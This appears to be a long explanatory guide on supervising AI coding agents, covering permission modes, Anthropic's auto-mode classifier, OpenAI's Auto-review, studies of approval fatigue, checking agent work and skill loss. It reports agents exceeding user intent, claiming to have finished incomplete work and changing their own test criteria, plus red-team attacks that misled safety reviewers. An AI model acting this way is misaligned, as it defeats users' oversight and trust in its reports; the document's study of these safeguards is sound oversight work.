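| Auto | Anything that the user's rules, the built-in exemptions or the classifier allow |
| Don't ask | Reads and actions approved in advance; it refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

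The user can add rules for particular actions. An allow rule lets an action run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action in every mode. Allow rules work best for commands that do much the same thing every time, such as the one that runs a project's tests. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` removes most of the protection, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes or uploads files.

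Codex relies more on its sandbox. By default it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to do something outside it.

### Why do people stop reading the prompts?

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 about permission prompts. Only 47.7 per cent of those surveyed said they read the prompts carefully. About a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some people who checked the agent's work closely still skimmed its prompts.

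In the survey, 76.6 per cent of practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write files, delete them or gain higher privileges. But the prompt may not make the risk visible. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

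Many people respond by getting rid of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June, 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

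*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105 cases, the action had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a sensible decision. A setting that asks about everything may therefore lead to less review than one that asks about a few important actions.

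### How does auto mode decide?

In auto mode, Claude Code takes each proposed action through a fixed order of checks. Anthropic lists many exceptions, but the main steps are:

1. The harness compares the action with the user's rules. It ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit those in the working folder, except for certain protected files such as Claude's own settings.
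3. It sends most other actions, including many shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier approves, the action goes ahead. If not, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness asks the user about the next action. If she approves it, auto mode resumes.

Claude Code asks the user about some actions without waiting for repeated blocks. It still prompts her when an action matches one of her own ask rules or uses a tool whose developer requires her answer. It also asks the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the working folder. When it recognises a command that would delete her home folder or another critical folder, it asks her in the terminal and refuses the command if she doesn't respond within two minutes.

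The classifier normally receives the user's messages, most of Claude's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. Leaving out the results keeps any instructions planted in a file or web page away from the classifier. But without the results, the classifier may be unable to tell whether Claude found a file's name in a search or made it up.

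The classifier has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a second stage that rechecks flagged actions to limit needless interruptions. In Anthropic's original tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions by its employees' agents, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. However, the full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

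For this reason, a vague approval isn't supposed to be enough. By default the classifier blocks a force push, which can overwrite other people's work in a shared project. To clear the block, the user has to name both the action and the branch. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even a specific approval doesn't work, and she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

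Suppose the consultant runs her receipts job in Claude Code. Claude can list the folder, open the PDFs and save a new spreadsheet without involving the classifier. A script that extracts text would probably go to the classifier, which should approve it. If Claude tried to delete the original receipts with a command, the classifier should block it, because the files existed before the session and she had asked Claude not to delete them.

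But if Claude used its editing tool to overwrite her calendar file, the classifier would not check the edit, because the file is in the working folder. Anthropic exempts such edits because programmers can review them through version control, which keeps a history of a project's files. A folder of receipts usually has no such history, so the consultant would depend on the copies that Claude Code saves before editing.

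### How does OpenAI's Auto-review differ?

OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in the version from May, describes how a separate Codex agent takes over approvals at the edge of the sandbox:

1. The main agent works inside the sandbox, where routine actions need no review.
2. When it wants to go further, for example to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere, it requests approval.
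3. Codex sends the request to the reviewer instead of the user.
4. The reviewer approves or denies it and gives a reason.
5. After a denial, the main agent must find a substantially safer way to continue, or stop and ask the user.

OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer can read tool results and the main agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts. This may let it find out who owns a file, but it also has to read text that an attacker could have planted.

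Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it again. Codex still asks the user for approval before it operates an application through the screen.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask in three, so the user had three requests to consider instead of 720.

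In a separate test on artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Testers misled it into approving commands that the user hadn't authorised. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't catch a mistake inside a folder where the agent may write freely.

### Was Anthropic right to change the default?

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code on its individual and Team plans. It argued that the default should depend on how people actually use permission prompts, which may be much less carefully than Anthropic would like.

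#### What does a 97 per cent approval rate mean?

Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click by reflex. But a high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if only one in 100 were dangerous. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives, and OpenAI presents this as a strength.

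The rejected plans show that users do object, but a plan gives them much more to object to than a single action does. If a user had a 3 per cent chance of objecting to each of 16 independent choices in a plan, she would reject about 39 per cent of plans. She may also reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design. To find out whether people notice danger, a researcher has to show them something they clearly ought to refuse.

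#### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat.

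Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. For these testers and commands, adding a human prompt to every action would have made very little difference.

But the testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command than somebody paid to finish an exercise, and she knows which folders matter. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits approval fatigue, but it may also be because people who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

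The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably also helped the classifier. Its earlier misses mostly came from the harder problem of deciding whether the user had consented. A classifier also has to allow safe commands, because one that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones and been useless. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed both the classifier and the comparison.

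People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Those who reviewed each of the 18 actions individually blocked about 60 per cent of the ones that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass, and allowed 94 per cent of the ones the task required. They saw fewer prompts than people in Anthropic's study, and the prompts described each action in plain language, so the 13.6 per cent in that study isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

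#### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model checked them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

This comparison uses real work, but Anthropic didn't assign people to the two modes at random. If users switch to manual approval for their riskiest jobs, manual sessions will contain more harm even if the prompts help. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions.

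Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, did some of the testing. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a project was public. When Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the classifier's overall miss rate had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were much more malicious than ordinary mistakes, so the 7 per cent doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in everyday use.

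#### The remaining 11 per cent

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads).

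If over a year an agent proposed ten commands like those in the study, and the classifier had an independent 89 per cent chance of catching each one, it would have only a 31 per cent chance of catching all ten. Willison therefore prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

In independent tests, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the classifier considerably weaker when requests are vague. Anthropic's evidence still supports auto mode over approving requests carelessly or having no checks at all. It gives much weaker support for auto mode over having a user carefully read a small number of important requests.

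### What does the user still decide?

In auto mode, the user makes fewer decisions during the job and more in advance. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The article is Anthropic's own account of satisfied customers, but it shows where some experienced users still want to be consulted.

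Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, he switches to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto checks each tool call himself when Claude works on live systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

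These choices depend on how much harm a mistake would likely do. A rule that blocks every email takes a minute to write and applies even when the user is asleep. Checking a change to a live payment system takes longer, but it may happen only once a week, so she is more likely to pay attention. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

#### A rule has to settle something

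In Yan's experiment, 35 people set rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision.

People who set rules blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with about 60 per cent for people who reviewed every action. When a prompt for one of those actions appeared, the people who set rules approved it 67 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent in the other group. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. However, the assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan put all the participants recruited later in the group that set rules.

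In a third group, a model approved some actions and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants still approved 46 per cent of those requests. So users can still make bad decisions when a classifier correctly refers an action to them. If a user never wants an agent to delete client files, for example, blocking that action protects her better than having the agent ask each time.

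#### Writing the limits into the brief

The user also sets permissions through the wording of her request. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and an LLM-based permission checker approves. When the request specifies the user's own files, the checker blocks the same action.

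With such limits added, the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and a third tool approved 8–26 per cent of forbidden actions, down from 67–92 per cent, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits in place, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so the results show the effect of a complete brief, whereas users can only include the limits they think of.

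The longer brief for the consultant's receipts already contains such limits, including a ban on emailing anyone. Anthropic's classifier treats limits stated in the conversation as reasons to block an action, even one it would normally allow. But it rereads them from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove them. A deny rule is safer for any limit that must stay in force.

She can also approve a plan instead of each step. In Claude Code, she can read the plan, ask for changes, and then either let auto mode carry it out or approve each edit herself. For the receipts, checking the agent's list of items to include is probably more useful than answering 40 requests to open files.

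### Which setting applies now?

Auto mode was originally off by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

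According to Anthropic, by 24 November current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal or VS Code, unless the user had chosen another default or their organisation had turned auto mode off. Claude Code starts in Manual mode for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law and, in the newest versions, for automated runs with no user present, unless someone has chosen another mode.

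OpenAI's May documentation for Codex describes Auto-review as a setting that replaces the human reviewer. Without Auto-review, requests to leave the sandbox go to the user.

When Mollick wrote his advice in July, asking first was the default, but many new Claude users now have to choose it. Auto mode might not have held back his email, because he had asked the agent to "answer any outstanding messages", which a classifier could reasonably take as permission to send. A user who wants only a draft should say so in the request. If she wants the same limit on later jobs, she should also require approval for every email.

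## What does checking an agent's work demand, and what happens to skill?

A classifier can take over most approvals, but the user still has to judge whether the finished work is right. Most developers who use agents say that their workload has fallen and that checking the work is hard. Checking requires skills that people used to practise by doing the work themselves, so heavy delegation may erode those skills.

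### What 203 developers reported

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed people who use coding agents. Over five weeks in August and September 2026, they collected 583 responses, 492 through social media and referrals and 91 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise unusable, then 251 from the social media group that took less than 13 minutes, then seven that looked suspicious on closer reading. The remaining 203 people had used agents for a median of 12 months. Nearly two-thirds lived in the United States, and 79 per cent used Claude Code.

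The respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Some 53 per cent of them gave testing a 4 or 5, and 34 per cent gave planning the same. Yet 12 per cent supervised even testing closely, and 13 per cent let the agent plan independently. The ratings varied more by developer than by activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variance, and differences between activities only 2.1 per cent.

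Developers may still consider the task. The other 70.3 per cent of the variance includes measurement error and personal combinations, such as trusting the agent with documentation but not with debugging. Still, Wu and colleagues suspect that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes, and recommend that teams agree on permissions.

Fifty-seven per cent of the developers watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent), or had changed more than they asked (51 per cent). Only about a third stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command, which permission settings can stop, though they do little about misunderstandings.

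#### Careful readers, careless approvers

About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other respondents. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Reading the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because an agent's actions may leave no trace in the code. If an agent uploads a file of passwords while fixing a bug, the fix can still look perfect. Only 20 per cent of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

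Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Some of the quick approvals were probably sensible, since a familiar, harmless command needs little thought.

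#### Less work, but harder

Most respondents (83 per cent) said agents reduced their workload. But 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of the sample said both. Both can be true because, for example, a developer who spends 90 minutes checking instead of four hours programming has less work but loses the routine parts that were easy.

Fifty-nine per cent of people found it very demanding to understand code somebody else wrote. Slightly fewer said the same of tracking changes across files and sessions, and of not knowing whether the output was correct and complete. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

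When the researchers asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 66 per cent of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability. One respondent wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible", and the researchers used those three words as categories. About a third of the answers mentioned better limits on what the agent may do, about a third mentioned a clearer view of what it is doing and why, and 19 per cent mentioned ways to contain or undo mistakes. Altogether, 59 per cent mentioned at least one of the three. Each would make supervision less demanding; for example, a developer who can undo a change doesn't have to catch every fault in advance.

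All of this is self-reported, and people may remember their reviewing as more careful than it was. The sample isn't representative, and strict screening may have removed some honest people who answer quickly. The associations don't show what causes what. People may approve code they don't understand because supervision is demanding, or they may find supervision demanding because they don't understand the code.

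### Supervision starts before the agent does

Two other studies looked at what supervisors do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They describe four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits and standing instructions before a task
- planning the task with the agent
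- watching it work
- reviewing the result

The developers talked most about reviewing and rarely watched the agent work. They split large jobs into small tasks that finished quickly, which probably left little to watch. One developer agreed on test cases with the agent, had it run them after writing the code, and read the results first. If something failed, he sent the work back without reading all the code.

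In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents. The researchers identified seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. "Teach" means sending the agent a correction, and "update assets" means recording a lesson for next time, for example in an instruction file. Waiting is a separate stage because people deliberately turned to something else, such as another agent or YouTube.

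Park and colleagues then used the stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. In one thread, a developer recommends writing a one-line definition of done before the agent starts, such as "this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". The reviewer can then quickly run the test and look at the list of changed files. Any other work the agent did is outside the task, even if it looks useful.

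In both studies, developers put effort into planning so they would have less to check and repair later. Neither study measured whether this worked. The Reddit threads were also the ones with the most material on supervision, so they are a better source of ideas than of evidence about typical practice.

### Why is an agent's work hard to check?

Someone who writes a program learns along the way why each part is there, but a reviewer has to work that out from the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size and first spent quite a while finding out how the agent's code worked. Another said he had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

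**Errors can look like good work.** A colleague's rough draft often shows where she struggled, but an agent's mistakes may look as polished as the rest of its work. In the survey, 51 per cent of developers had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible, and 41 per cent often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

**Tests can share the agent's misunderstanding.** Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to add free delivery for orders over £50. She means the amount the customer pays, but the agent uses the price before discounts. It then writes a test that expects free delivery on a £60 order with a £15 discount, and the test passes. More tests from the same agent would probably repeat the mistake and pass too.

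Some of the developers in the interviews nevertheless treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Others judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. The developers were also inclined to trust the agent in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to notice mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That seems fair, but some shortcuts are riskier than others. A passing test is good evidence if the user chose what it tests, but much weaker if the agent did.

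### Ways to make checking easier

Smaller changes reduce rereading. Suppose a change has eight parts that take five minutes each to review, and each part has a one-in-five chance of needing one correction. If the reviewer takes them all together, there is an 83 per cent chance that she has to send something back. She then has to reread the whole change, so her review takes about 73 minutes on average. If she reviews the parts separately, she rereads only the faulty ones, and her average is 48 minutes. She still has to check that the parts work together, so splitting a job too finely can take more time than it saves.

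A user can catch problems like the shop owner's by agreeing on tests beforehand. If she had written down at the start that a £60 order with a £15 discount should be charged for delivery, the agent's first version would have failed the test. She doesn't need to know how to program, because the agent can turn her examples into tests. The most useful examples are close to a boundary, where two readings of the rule give different answers. She should also tell the agent not to change the tests without asking, because some of the developers on Reddit had seen agents change their own criteria halfway through.

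Programmers can automate some checks. One of the Reddit users had set up a hook, which is code that the harness runs at a fixed point, to run the most relevant test after every edit. The agent can then detect that it has broken something before it builds more changes on top. The hook runs even when the model would have overlooked a written instruction to run the test.

The user can also ask the agent for **evidence with each claim**. In the consultant's longer brief, each row of the expense sheet includes the name of the receipt file, so she can open any doubtful one in seconds. For a program, the evidence might be test output or a screenshot of the new page. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also suggests comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, since the two may differ. This evidence shows whether the agent did what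 it reported, but not whether that was the right thing to do.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing the reviewer by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many she finds. This estimates the share of failures she catches, which largely determines whether delegating risky work is worthwhile. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If she finds seven of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 93 per cent, and real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an employer could use such tests for surveillance.

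No method helps much if reviewers are short of time, as they probably were at the software company where each reviewer's workload roughly doubled. Wu and colleagues advise managers to count supervision as part of the work.

### Bainbridge's argument

The worry about skill is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators rather than remove them.

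She starts from the fact that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. In a passage reproduced by Inner Airmanship (2018), she calls what is left "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and says designers have often given little thought to supporting the person who does them. The operator's main jobs are now to watch the system and to take over when it fails. Taking over requires the skill to control the process by hand and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. People keep these abilities by using them, but the machine now does the work that gave them practice. When it fails, the operator is out of practice, and the situation is probably unusual and needs more skill than normal.

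Wu and colleagues also take from Bainbridge the point that a more reliable system gives people less practice at catching its remaining failures. A user stays alert when her agent makes a mistake in one task out of three, but if it makes one in every 300, she may miss it, even though she is better off overall.

Some evidence suggests that people lose skills they already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. In aviation, research suggests that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.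 Supervising an agent requires similar skills. For software, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found concern and self-reports, but no causal evidence yet that experienced programmers lose ability.

### Learning a library with AI help

Experiments give firmer evidence about learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial as part of an Anthropic research programme. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

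The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of about 15 percentage points or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Anthropic gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, though the second figure is nearer 65 in its chart. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. However, everyone in that group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

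The gap was largest for questions about debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because finding out why code fails is a large part of supervising an agent that writes it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the people with AI and sorted them by how they had used it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
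|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

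The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. This suggests AI assistance need not prevent learning, but the participants chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, and the 86 per cent comes from only two people.

The trial tested a chatbot. Anthropic expects agents such as Claude Code to have a stronger effect, because they leave the user even less to do. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants would have known a month later.

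#### The same question with a coding agent

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested that in a newer experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students program a variant of noughts and crosses for the web. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that the student had to write or adapt the code. Each student then answered 12 questions about the code they had submitted.

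The students with the agent produced more accurate programs in less time, but understood them much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When both groups then had to add features with only the chatbot's help, the agent group did not do clearly better, despite starting from better code. The researchers' analysis suggests that two effects cancelled out, since the better code was easier to extend but the students understood it less.

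The students' understanding also varied with how they reviewed the agent's edits. Those who accepted changes file by file scored 78 per cent on the comprehension questions, against 66 per cent for those who accepted everything at once and 62 per cent for those who simply sent the next prompt. But only seven students reviewed file by file, and they already knew more about web programming. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average, so reading an agent's code may not teach as much as writing it. The students recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it.

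The comparison is somewhat artificial, because an ordinary chatbot would have written the whole program on request. It therefore measures the value of writing code more than the difference between two products. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. A better model would probably have written better code, but there's no obvious reason the students would have understood more of it.

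### Does supervising build other skills?

One reply is that people who delegate instead practise specifying what they want, designing the overall solution and judging the result. A programmer who forgets the exact form of a command can look it up, and for many tasks knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to code. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise expect a developer's main skill to shift from mastering syntax to design, critique and review.

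People can probably learn to supervise, too. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people rated their own ability with Claude Code before and after training. Their average rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of 5, and their rating for dealing with an agent that had gone off track rose from 3.04 to 3.67. But there was no comparison group, and these ratings measure confidence, which can rise without people catching any more of an agent's mistakes.

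The reply also doesn't fully account for the trial's results. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because they expect that skill to matter less. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which a supervisor would use, and the AI group still did worse.

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Their concern is reasonable, but their paper argues for it without testing it. The two programming experiments show that people learn less about a new task when AI does it, but not that years of supervising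 agents would make an expert worse.

#### The manner of use

Research outside programming also suggests that AI's effect on skill depends on whether learners do the practice themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 secondary-school students, in which access to a plain GPT-4 tutor improved practice scores in mathematics by 48 per cent. In a later exam without the tutor, these students scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while the AI only assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures. The two trials taught different skills, so their results aren't directly comparable.

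Studies are harder to interpret when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in what they have learned, depending on whether the AI replaced their practice or added to it.

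A user who wants to learn can therefore write a first attempt and have the agent criticise it, or have the agent do the work and then ask it questions until she can explain the result herself. Claude Code has learning and explanatory modes meant for this. Both approaches take time, so they make most sense for skills she will need to check later work. The consultant, for example, loses little if she forgets how to write a spreadsheet formula, but she can't check an expense sheet if she forgets which expenses Harlow will pay for.

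Some developers already choose their tasks this way. In the survey, 51 per cent said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. One Reddit user quoted by Park and colleagues delegates most of the coding but periodically rewrites "one risky function or migration" by hand to keep a mental map of the system.

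## What changes when one person runs several agents?

If an agent can work for 20 minutes without help, its user can start a second and a third in the meantime. The tools now make that easy, but every agent eventually needs an answer, a correction or a review, and the same person has to provide them all.

### How do the tools keep the agents apart?

Either the user starts several agents herself, or one agent starts others. Johnston and colleagues describe each Codex agent as working in its own thread, with a largely independent workspace. The user can hand out several jobs from the desktop app, move between the threads, and step in where an agent needs help.

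A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. Aha! Mind's *Subagents, Hooks, Scheduled Tasks, Agent Management, Voice, and Much More*, a repost of Google's account of Antigravity 2.0, explains that the main agent can copy itself, use a ready-made role or write a new one for the job. Subagents get the same tools and permissions as the main agent.

Subagents also save space in the main agent's context window. In the receipts job, a subagent could read all 31 PDFs and return only a table, which would keep the PDFs' text out of the main agent's context. But the main agent then has only the subagent's report to work from. If the table gives £23.50 for the taxi without a note that the receipt was illegible, the main agent has no indication that the figure may be wrong.

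Two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. Programmers avoid this with *worktrees*, separate working copies of a project created with Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Antigravity sets up a worktree when the user asks for one at the start of a conversation. If several subagents need to work in isolation, the main agent creates the worktrees and cleans them up afterwards. Somebody still has to combine the copies at the end, and the changes can conflict then.

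Antigravity and Cowork both offer scheduled tasks, which start without the user. In Antigravity, she chooses a time, a prompt and a project, and the agent runs in the background and leaves a conversation she can continue. Google's examples include a daily digest of open pull requests and an hourly check on a live system. When the feature came out in May 2026, these tasks always ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scheduled tasks suit work that hardly varies, because nobody rereads the brief before each run. If the consultant scheduled her expense sheet for every quarter and Harlow changed its expense categories, the agent would keep using the old ones.

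### Antigravity's manager view

Antigravity has had a window for running several agents, called the manager, since its launch. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes Google's explanation that no product then had a graphical interface built around agents, and that the company wanted to prove such an interface worked.

Someone who supervises several agents can't read every command they run. Google therefore had the agents produce *artifacts*, such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which the user can look over quickly. She can comment on an artifact much as she would on a shared document, and the agent takes the comment into account without stopping. According to the AI Engineer conference's account of a Google demonstration, the manager also has an inbox that collects requests needing her attention. In that demonstration, an agent added a small information card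 to a web page of artworks and returned a recording of itself using the card, with a blue circle marking the mouse.

Google's current guide goes too far in claiming that artifacts "solve the trust gap" because a developer no longer has to read the code to verify a fix. A recording is good evidence that the card opened when the agent clicked on it, but it can't show what happens in situations the agent didn't try. If the agent has misunderstood the request, as with the shop owner's free delivery, a recording of the mistake will look like a success.

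Antigravity's agent manager became a separate application in version 2.0, which added parallel subagents and scheduled tasks, according to Google's *Building the agentic future* (2026). The manager also organises work into projects, which can cover several folders and have their own permissions, so a user can let agents run commands freely on a test website and still require approval for everything in a client's files. The split from the code editor confused some existing users. The Pragmatic Engineer's writer ended up with two applications with different names, neither of which was a code editor.

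As of late November, Google describes five main artifacts: task lists, implementation plans, code changes, screenshots, and a walkthrough that summarises the finished work and how to test it. The agent writes an implementation plan when the user types `/plan` and normally waits for her to review it.

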